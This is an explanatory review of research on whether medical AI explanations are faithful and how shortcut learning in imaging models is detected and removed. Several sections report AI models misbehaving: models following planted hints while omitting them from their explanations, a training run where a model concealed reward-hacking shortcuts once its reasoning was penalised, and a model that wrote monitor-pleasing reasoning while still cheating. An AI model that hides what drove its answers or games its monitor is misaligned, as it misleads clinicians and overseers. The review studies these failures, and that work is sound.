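One question described a newborn girl with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asked what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. It cited five concepts:

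| Concept removed | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Facial abnormalities | No |
| Heart defect | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model's answer did not depend on the face or the mother's substance use, though the model cited both. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

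A true explanation can get a low score when several findings are each enough for the diagnosis. Suppose a doctor thinks a heart attack is as likely as not, then learns of three independent findings that each multiply the odds by 10. The odds become 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Removing any one finding would leave them at 100 to 1, or 99.0%. The diagnosis would stay the same, so the doctor would score 0 even though all three findings contributed to it. Removing the findings together, or recording how far the model's probability falls, would be a fairer test.

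The score can also be too high, because a model may change its answer even when the clinical details stay the same. GPT-4o-mini did this on one of three reworded versions of the newborn's case. In the worked example, DiGeorge syndrome was the model's own conclusion and does not appear among the findings in the published summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If they removed nothing of substance, the changed answer shows only that the model was inconsistent.

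Bolla and colleagues reworded all the questions in this way, so it is possible to compare the two kinds of change:

| Model | Answer changed after removal of a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

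For three of the six models, removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer no more often than harmless rewording did. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole question and removal only part of it. Still, OpenBioLLM's score of 28% is hardly evidence of faithful reasoning, since rewording alone changed half of its answers.

These two problems may also explain the study's most surprising result, that correct answers had a lower average score (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. That may be true, but the same difference would appear if the models were reasoning well. When several findings point to the right disease, a model tends to be correct and to stay correct after losing one of them. An unsure model is more often wrong, and a small change can change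 its answer. The other results fit this explanation, since scores were higher on hard questions than on easy ones, and lower for answers that a model gave consistently when the researchers repeated the question.

The researchers also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation, which is reasonable because two models can learn the same shortcut. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. The 9% is hard to interpret, though, because a single model answering the same question repeatedly shared only 3 to 13% of its concepts between runs. Some of the differences may be in wording, as when one answer cites "cardiac anomalies" and another cites the abnormal vessel.

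### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Researchers can avoid the problem of duplicate evidence by adding a hint to the question, because they then know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint must have caused most of these errors.

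ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases with a wrong hint. An explanation that supports the wrong option with medical arguments and omits the hint is unfaithful. These omissions are the clearest evidence of unfaithful medical reasoning in these studies, and they come from larger and newer models than most of the other results. Xu and colleagues' downloadable models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and both their study and Bolla and colleagues' included GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. None of the studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026.

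Barez and colleagues note that hint tests can overstate the problem. A model may leave a hint out of its explanation because the person who wrote the hint already knows about it. A line that names the correct option is also a stronger hint than most of what a doctor would type. But a referral note can contain a hint too, and Buckley and colleagues found that even mild hints can mislead a model. The doctor who reads the explanation may not have written the note, and would have no way of knowing that the note had determined the answer.

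### Reasoning about similar cases

Experienced doctors are supposed to reason in similar ways about similar patients. For chest pain, a cardiologist has a familiar list of possible causes and of findings that separate them. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) asked whether language models also reason similarly about similar cases. He gave 50 difficult published cases to five models from late 2025 and early 2026, wording the request three ways, which produced 750 pieces of reasoning.

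GPT-5.4 converted each piece of reasoning into a graph, a diagram that links findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. Patel then compared pairs of graphs and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Graphs for similar cases averaged 0.475, and those for dissimilar cases averaged 0.472. When two models were both right about a case, their graphs were only slightly more similar than when both were wrong (0.488 against 0.484). Patel warns that an audit of a model's reasoning on one case may not apply to the next, even if the patients have much in common.

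But the measure was poor at detecting shared clinical content. About 89% of the score came from the form of the graph, such as the mix of supporting and opposing links. The names of the findings and diagnoses hardly overlapped, even for similar cases. When GPT-5.4 processed the same text twice, the clinical content of the two graphs matched by only 43%. Patel accepts that the models may have a consistent approach that his method missed.

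The study also didn't include doctors for comparison, so nobody knows how similar their reasoning would look on this scale. Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't show whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. A model could give the same textbook account of every case of chest pain without using it to reach the diagnosis, or give a different and accurate account each time.

### Why training the reasoning to look clinical could backfire

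If doctors want clinical reasons, developers may be tempted to reward a model for writing them. An accident at Google shows the risk of training a model on its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Here a shortcut means an easy way to get a task marked as done, not a misleading pattern in medical data. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

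Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat on its tasks.

Neither example is medical, but the same could happen with a diagnosis. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it cites a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung. The model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the drain, or by learning to write about the edge of the lung while still using the drain. In the second case, the training would have removed the sentence that could have alerted a radiologist to the model's reliance on the drain. A developer who wants to change what a model relies on has to test its diagnoses, for example on patients without drains.

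### What a clinician may infer from a good rationale

A good rationale can support a diagnosis even if it doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a model suggests a blood clot in the lung and cites recent surgery, a swollen calf and a fast pulse. The doctor can confirm these findings in the record and at the bedside, and knows that they make a clot more likely. The doctor should also look for evidence against a clot, since the model may have left it out.

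The doctor can't infer that these findings led the model to its answer. The referral letter may have mentioned a suspected clot, and the model may have repeated the suspicion and then listed findings that fit. To check, the doctor could delete the suspicion from the letter and ask again in a new conversation. If the diagnosis changes, the suspicion probably influenced it, though the model might also give different answers to the same letter. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model reached it without the suspicion in this case.

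A good rationale also doesn't show that the model will be right about the next patient. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose a way to score how accurate, coherent and complete a model's reasoning is, but they state that a high score is not direct evidence of the model's internal process or its general competence. To find out how a model will perform on patients without a swollen calf, a hospital has to test it on such patients.

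A doctor has a specific reason to doubt the answer if the written reasoning cites a finding the patient does not have, confuses two diseases or shows that the model relied on the referral letter. The absence of such signs is a much weaker reason to trust the answer, because explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hints that had misled the models. Researchers have also given doctors wrong advice to test how often they notice a flaw when the rationale reads well.

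## Why do accuracy tests and heat maps miss shortcuts?

An image classifier returns a score without written reasoning, so developers usually check for shortcuts by measuring its accuracy on new cases and looking at heat maps of single images. Either check can miss a shortcut when a model reaches correct diagnoses through one, and can also cast doubt on a sound model.

### What accuracy leaves out

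Developers usually make an internal test by setting aside part of the data they collected, so it contains the same shortcuts as the training data. A larger test of the same kind only measures the same inflated accuracy more precisely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the same correlations are often present in the data developers use to choose between candidate models, so developers may pick the model that exploits the shortcut best.

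Testing a model on images from another hospital can expose a shortcut that works only at the first hospital, such as the typeface on its images, but not one that works at both, such as a visible chest drain. The two hospitals may also use the same portable machine for their sickest patients, in which case the test would not expose a model that relies on signs of that machine.

Accuracy may fall at the second hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The hospital may see milder cases, which are harder for anyone to spot, or its labels may follow different rules, as Cohen and colleagues found with pneumonia.

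An average can hide a shortcut in either kind of test. Suppose a test includes 50 collapsed lungs, 40 with a drain and 10 without, and the model finds 38 of the 40 and 5 of the 10, or 86% overall. In an emergency department where only one in ten patients with a collapsed lung has a drain, the same model would find about 55%. Reporting the two groups separately would help, but someone has to record who had a drain, and ten patients are too few to estimate the detection rate without a drain precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

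### How a heat map is computed

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the most popular methods in *Grad-CAM*. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, it works like this:

1. The network processes the X-ray in layers. Its last convolutional layer (the last one that keeps track of position) produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. A_k(i, j) is the value of map k in cell (i, j).
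2. The method calculates how much the score y for "collapsed lung" would change if each of those values rose slightly. Averaging this over all Z cells of a map gives the map's weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero: heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j)).
4. Software stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

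Because step 3 adds the patterns together, the map shows where the model found evidence but not what that evidence was. Suppose one feature map responds to tubes and another to the edge of a collapsed lung, and both have the value 2 in a cell where a drain crosses the lung edge. A model that gives tubes a weight of 0.9 and edges a weight of 0.1 gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 for that cell. A model with the weights reversed also gets 2. The cell is equally bright in both heat maps, although one model relies mostly on the drain and the other mostly on the lung edge. The maps differ only where a tube or an edge appears alone.

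The grids are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with 14 × 14 grids, and on an X-ray 35 cm wide each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, enough to hold both a drain and a lung edge. They acknowledge that their map can locate a cat in a photograph but does not make clear why the network classified the animal as a tiger cat.

Setting negative totals to zero also hides shortcuts that lower a model's score for a disease. If a sticking plaster lowers the score for melanoma, the melanoma heat map will leave the plaster blank.

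### Do heat maps depend on the model?

A heat map can explain a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not apply to new images.

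When the researchers randomised the network, Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but those of two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly did. Those two methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several parts of the network had been randomised, even though the signs of the underlying values no longer matched those in the original maps. A person judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for good explanations.

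Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) later tested eight methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check again, but so did the two methods that had failed in 2018, possibly because the pass mark was different. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task, using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed there too. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model and still misrepresent how the model works.

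Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps located disease, using a score that reaches 1 when a map covers the diseased area and nothing else. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. A fixed map, made by averaging the locations of collapsed lungs in other patients, scored 0.142 without using the patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM's score did not differ significantly from the fixed map's. Only one method, XRAI, scored significantly higher, and it failed the randomisation check.

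The researchers criticized most methods for producing different maps for two separately trained copies of a network. This criticism is weaker, because equally accurate copies can rely on different features, in which case faithful maps would differ.

### Agreement with radiologists

Another common check compares heat maps with outlines radiologists have drawn around the disease. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, counted how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the outline. The rate averaged 0.376 over ten findings for Grad-CAM, while an earlier study had measured 0.814 for a radiologist. Results were worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 37 marked the right slice of the scan and none marked the core of the lesion.

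These figures are a good reason not to use a heat map to find a lesion, but they are weaker evidence about whether the map faithfully shows what the model relied on. If a model relies on a side marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and miss the disease. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a model that detects fractures only by whether the marker is "R" or "L". A method that highlighted random bones would sometimes hit a fracture by luck, so it would outscore one that correctly highlighted the marker every time.

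Disagreement can also be innocent. For an enlarged heart, radiologists outline the whole heart, while a model may need only its edges.

Heat maps sometimes expose a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that a model had wrongly diagnosed as a collapsed lung. The maps from all four methods they compared, including Grad-CAM, highlighted the chest tube. The tube was visible, and radiologists already knew to look for this cue.

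### Hiding the part that should matter

A more direct test is to hide the relevant part of the image and see whether the model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, covering five conditions: enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, collapsed lung and effusion (fluid around the lung). They trained separate models on whole X-rays, on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and on the lungs alone. Because a blacked-out lung still shows the lung's shape, they also made versions that hid a whole rectangle around the lungs or kept only that rectangle.

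Models trained and tested on X-rays with the entire rectangle around the lungs hidden still did well, with an AUC for pneumonia of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the rest of the image must have contained more predictive information than those three facts.

This shows that clues exist outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary model uses them. To test that, the researchers gave masked X-rays to the models trained on whole ones. For all five conditions, these models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. An earlier version of *Mask of truth* (2024) reports AUCs for effusion of 0.86 with the lungs hidden, 0.47 with only the lungs visible and 0.91 with only the rectangle visible.

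The 0.47 is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because effusion collects around the lungs, where a tight outline may cut it off, and the model was trained on whole X-rays, not on lungs against a black background. The 0.86 is harder to explain. Some fluid may have remained visible outside the outline, but a radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions in images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had not covered. He was only one reader, and he found some whole X-rays difficult too.

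Tests on X-rays from another hospital were inconclusive. The models trained without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63 on 22,004 NIH X-rays, which is consistent with their having learned clues specific to PadChest. But the models trained on the lungs alone, which could not have learned to use side markers in the corners, had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.60. They may have done poorly because they had never seen whole X-rays like the NIH's, because the NIH's labels are unreliable, or because the lung area itself contains traces of the hospital where the X-ray was taken.

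Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, training models to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre. When the researchers trained and tested models on the same kind of image, they got these results:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
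|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

From these figures, the models appeared to use the disc and not a shortcut. The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs only. The AUC of the disc-only models rose to 1.0, a perfect score, although nothing about the disease had changed. The models were evidently responding to size, and a large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, though doctors sometimes mistake it for one. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relied on it could be less accurate for some of them.

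The experiment doesn't prove that the models trained on whole photographs relied on disc size, because enlarging the visible area is not quite the same as enlarging the disc, and those models had no such cut-out to measure. The researchers also made heat maps with SHAP, a method that hides pieces of an image in many combinations to estimate what each contributes. SHAP highlighted the disc, but it would do so whether the model compared the cup with the disc or only measured the disc, so it could not rule out a reliance on disc size. On the chest X-rays, SHAP showed that pacemakers raised the score for an enlarged heart, but it also marked places at the edge of the image for no reason anyone could see.

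Looking inside the network was no more reliable. Just before giving its score, the network summarises each image in 1,024 numbers. Hiding the disc barely changed these numbers (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical), while showing only the disc changed them a lot (0.69). That would suggest the disc hardly matters, contrary to the AUCs. Hiding the disc probably had so little effect on the numbers because it leaves most of the photograph's pixels in place.

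### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Most of these checks work best when the auditor already has a shortcut in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, so an auditor would have to pick tagged X-rays to see the shortcut.

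The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, including heat maps. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for people using a method that tests a named concept, such as "tag". *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

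Auditors cannot see some of the cues that models use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that recognised a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts could see no sign of it. It also describes models that used sex and race to detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. A cue such as scanner noise may also cover the whole image. Wienholt and colleagues warn that their own maps then look nearly uniform and cannot isolate the cause.

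A model may use several cues at once. If a drain and a "portable" label are each enough to push the score over the threshold, erasing the drain won't change the diagnosis, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model ignores drains. When researchers blocked the cues that the knee X-ray models used, the models learned new ones. Several newer methods address some of these obstacles. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), for example, proposes grouping a model's heat maps by recurring spatial pattern. Without such methods, Cooke and colleagues note, experts have to go through large sets of heat maps by hand.

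Auditors outside the company that made a model often can't run these checks. Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal values, and a hospital that has bought a program may see only the program's scores. The hospital could black out parts of an X-ray and submit it again, if the program accepts edited images. To find out whether drains and the diagnosis tended to appear together in the training images, it would need those images or a reliable description of them, which the company may not share.

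## Which audits can find a shortcut, and can it then be removed?

Most studies of AI for medical images do not test for shortcuts, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, which analysed 37 of its 173 papers in detail. An auditor can look for a shortcut by comparing groups of patients, searching the model's internal numbers or editing the images. Each method needs different access to the model and misses different shortcuts.

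### Comparing patients with and without the cue

The simplest audit is to report the model's performance separately for patients with and without a suspected cue. It works on any program that returns a score, so a hospital can run it on a product it has bought. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* notes that this audit needs group labels and works best with large samples.

Labelling the cue accurately is difficult. Pedersen and colleagues had hand-made drain labels for NIH patients with a collapsed lung, but used a program's labels for everyone else. The program had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected by eye. Such errors put patients in the wrong group and tend to make the two groups look more alike.

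The classifier they tested, built on MedCLIP, had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. The gap is much smaller than in the copy of CheXNet, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77. But the smaller gap doesn't rule out that the model uses drains as a shortcut, and the labels are only part of the reason.

Pedersen and colleagues appear to have ranked patients with drains only against other patients with drains, and patients without drains only against each other. In that comparison, a model that detected only drains would give everyone in a group the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 in both groups, with no gap between them. A harder test compares patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who have a drain for some other reason, such as fluid around the lung. The same model would rank every one of those pairs wrongly.

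### Searching the model's internal numbers

An auditor who can see a diagnostic model's internal numbers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict other information from them, such as the patient's sex or hospital. If the probe succeeds, the model has encoded that information, but it may not use the information for the diagnosis.

For *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, researchers trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs. They used 10,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, chosen so that 99.5% of those with fluid came from women and 99.5% of those without came from men. The network learned to use sex as a shortcut. Across four test groups, men and women with and without fluid, its lowest accuracy was only 26%. A probe could read the patient's sex from the network's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.924.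 But the AUC was 0.909 for a network trained on balanced data, which did much better in its worst group, so an auditor with only the probe could hardly have told the two networks apart.

This is a problem for *SHORTKIT-ML*, a free toolkit with more than 20 detectors. It defines a shortcut as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E is the list of numbers a network uses to summarise an image, A is an attribute such as sex, and Y is the diagnosis. I, the mutual information, measures how much information E contains about A among patients with the same diagnosis. By this definition, a network that encodes sex but does not use it to make the diagnosis still has a shortcut.

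The detectors also vary in quality. The toolkit's developers ran 12 of them on artificial data with planted shortcuts of known strength. Three raised an alarm every time, even with no shortcut, and four never did, even with a strong one, so only the other five were informative. The developers recommend looking for agreement among detectors, and requiring alarms from at least 7 of the 12 did eliminate false alarms. But the weakest planted shortcut set off only five detectors, including the three that always go off, so this rule would miss it.

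On real X-rays, the developers leave out those three detectors and count the other ten. Between three and five of the ten detected sex in the networks tested on CheXpert, and two or three did on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Within each network, exactly the same detectors also detected age and race. The developers think this match comes from the yes-or-no thresholds, which can hide real differences between attributes, and do not treat it as a finding about age or race.

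*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* proposes OSCAR, a method that tries to measure how much a model uses a shortcut, here the patient's sex. It compares the audited model with two others, one trained for the same disease on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides every X-ray into squares, ranks the squares by their brightness in each model's heat map, and takes each square's median rank across all the test images. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely the audited model's ranking follows the sex model's after allowing for what both share with the balanced model.

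For the network with the extreme training set, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.92. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced, while the probe's AUC barely changed. So OSCAR tracked the shortcut much better than the probe. But to use OSCAR, an auditor needs the training data, labels for sex, aligned X-rays, and a heat-map method that reflects what the model uses.

OSCAR also averages over the whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that matters only for some patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, from the same laboratory at King's College London, groups the maps of individual images instead. The groups had different error rates, so a reviewer could start with the images in the groups with the highest rates. The auditor still has to name the attribute in advance.

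### Editing a disease into an X-ray

Comparing groups and reading a model's internal numbers can only reveal associations. Editing an image lets an auditor change one thing and see how the model responds. An auditor can erase a drain, for example, or add diseases, as Cooke and colleagues did.

The image editor RoentMod takes a real chest X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds noise to the X-ray, then removes it step by step, guided by the text, to produce an image of the same chest with the new disease. The researchers combined two existing programs without further training. One is RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from descriptions, and the other is an image-editing version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. RoentMod takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

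A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited X-rays without seeing the instructions given to the editor, and judged 93% realistic. Six of the requested diseases were visible in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the images meant to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules were visible in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped those two conditions.

They then took normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, added one disease to each, and gave the originals and the edited copies to four existing models. To compare the models, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole collection. All four models raised their scores for diseases that the researchers had not added. ELIXR was among the worst, with median rises of 58 to 75 percentiles for pneumonia and for oedema (fluid in the lungs). Ark+ was the steadiest, but adding a lung mass still raised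 its scores for everything else by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another depends on the editor adding only what they asked for, but it often enlarged the heart as well. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, which is reasonable because heart failure commonly causes both. It also appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases. A model was right to raise its score for an enlarged heart in those images. The researchers excluded images with unintended findings outside their list of eight diseases, but an enlarged heart was on the list, so these images stayed in.

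The enlarged hearts probably don't explain the whole effect. At most half of the non-oedema images showed one, so correctly detecting them is unlikely, on its own, to raise the median heart score much. Enlarged hearts also don't explain the rise in hernia scores, unless the models treat an enlarged heart as a sign of hernia. That would still be a shortcut, but the audit would have attributed it to the wrong disease.

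Traces of the editing itself are harder to rule out. On one of three computer measures of similarity, edited X-rays differed clearly more from the originals than the same patients' real follow-up X-rays did. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the editor may make changes no reader can see. If a model reacts to those changes, its scores could rise whatever disease the editor adds. The published test compared edited X-rays with untouched ones. A useful control would be to compare them with X-rays run through the editor without adding a disease. In the researchers' favour, one model's heat maps did shift towards the added disease when its scores for other diseases rose.

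### Asking dermatologists what changed

RoentMod can only test for cues that someone thinks to type in. An auditor can also use a generator to find image changes that affect the model's output, then ask doctors to describe them.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes such an audit of five systems that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic papers, and the fifth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. For each system, the researchers trained generators to redraw a photograph so that it still looked real and close to the original but received a different classification. Each photograph gave a pair of images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. An earlier version of the technique could also change features that had no effect on the output, so the researchers modified the training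 to discourage this.

Two dermatologists then separately examined thousands of these images in a blinded test, in random order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences. The systems relied partly on the pattern of pigment in the spot, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map would do little to reveal the reliance on colour balance, because colour balance has no particular place in the image.

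Colour balance is a worrying cue because a patient who photographs a mole under a warm lamp could get a different answer. It is less clear that the surrounding skin is a bad cue, since brown spots there can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. A dermatologist would take notice of them too.

The dermatologists' counts do not show how much each cue matters because, as DeGrave points out, the counts also depend on how many photographs the cue is relevant to, what the generator tends to alter and what the dermatologists can see. Both dermatologists might miss a faint change that has a large effect on the output. The method also requires the complete model. Several developers declined to provide theirs, so the audit left out some of the best-known systems.

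### Labelling the features inside a model

An auditor can also have an AI agent look for suspicious cues inside a model. Networks usually spread a concept such as "drain" over many internal numbers, none of which means much alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of features and allows only a few to be active at once, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

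Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied this to RAD-DINO, a network that turns each chest X-ray into a list of 768 numbers. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, with up to 64 of them active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at what each feature highlighted, described it, and rated from 0 to 10 how spurious it seemed.

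When the researchers asked specifically about tubes and drains, the agent gave 24 features a score of 8 or more. When they asked more broadly for cues that are not evidence of a collapsed lung, 38 features scored that high. Besides drains, these included heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip at its edge. Nobody had to suspect these cues beforehand, which is an advantage over probes and group comparisons.

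But the agent judges a feature by whether it looks like evidence, so it would probably mark down a faint texture that precedes disease but that medicine has not recognised. A cue with no recognisable appearance might get no useful label. Finding a feature in RAD-DINO also does not prove that a classifier built on it uses that feature.

### Removing a shortcut that has a name

Once auditors have found a shortcut, the developer can try to train a model that doesn't use it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares ways of doing this. In one experiment, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from CheXpert images chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

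The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats the images of the rare combinations during training until sex no longer predicts the disease. Most of the others split the network's summary of an image into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for sex, z₂, and add a penalty if the two parts are related:

loss = classification loss + λ D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy as D. Adversarial training uses a single summary and rewards the network for making sex hard to predict from it.

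They tested each network on the ordinary CheXpert test images and on a selection in which the link between sex and disease was the opposite of the one in training. They also checked how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the disease part of the summary, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified | Training time (minutes) |
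|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
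| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

The best removal methods raised the AUC on the ordinary test from 0.79 to 0.88, because the ordinary images did not have the strong link that the researchers had built into the training data. If a developer's test images had the same link, the shortcut would still help the untreated model. Removing it might then lower the AUC, and the developer might choose the wrong model.

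Plain rebalancing worked about as well as any other method on these X-rays. It left sex fairly easy to identify, but as the probe experiment showed, that doesn't necessarily mean the network used it. On retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut, adding distance correlation improved on rebalancing alone. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 without treatment, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both. In that experiment, the benefits became clear only when the link in the training data reached about 90%.

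All these methods require training images that are labeled for the shortcut. Rebalancing also requires some images in which the shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis, so that these can be repeated during training. The early COVID-19 collections would have had no such images, because an image's source revealed the diagnosis.

Some developers instead alter training images at random, for instance by covering patches of them, which requires no labels. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh warn in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) that this can hide small signs of disease and does not target the shortcut. They train a network to imitate the internal activity of a teacher network without the bias, so the developer first has to find data to train that teacher.

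### Correcting a model without retraining all of it

Many hospitals and smaller companies build on a large pretrained network that they cannot retrain. Kina and Petersen's method leaves that network unchanged and corrects for the difference in disease rates between patients with and without the cue.

For example, suppose 80% of the training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung (odds of 4 to 1), compared with 10% of those without (odds of 1 to 9). A classifier that has learned these rates gives one patient with a drain a probability of 80% and one without a drain 25%. Dividing each patient's odds by the odds for their group leaves the evidence from the rest of the image. For the patient with the drain, this is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so the rest of the image did not change the odds. For the other patient, it is 1/3 ÷ 1/9 = 3, so the rest of the image tripled them. If both groups had a disease rate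 of 50%, the corrected probabilities would be 50% and 75%, and the patient without the drain would rank as the more likely to have a collapsed lung.

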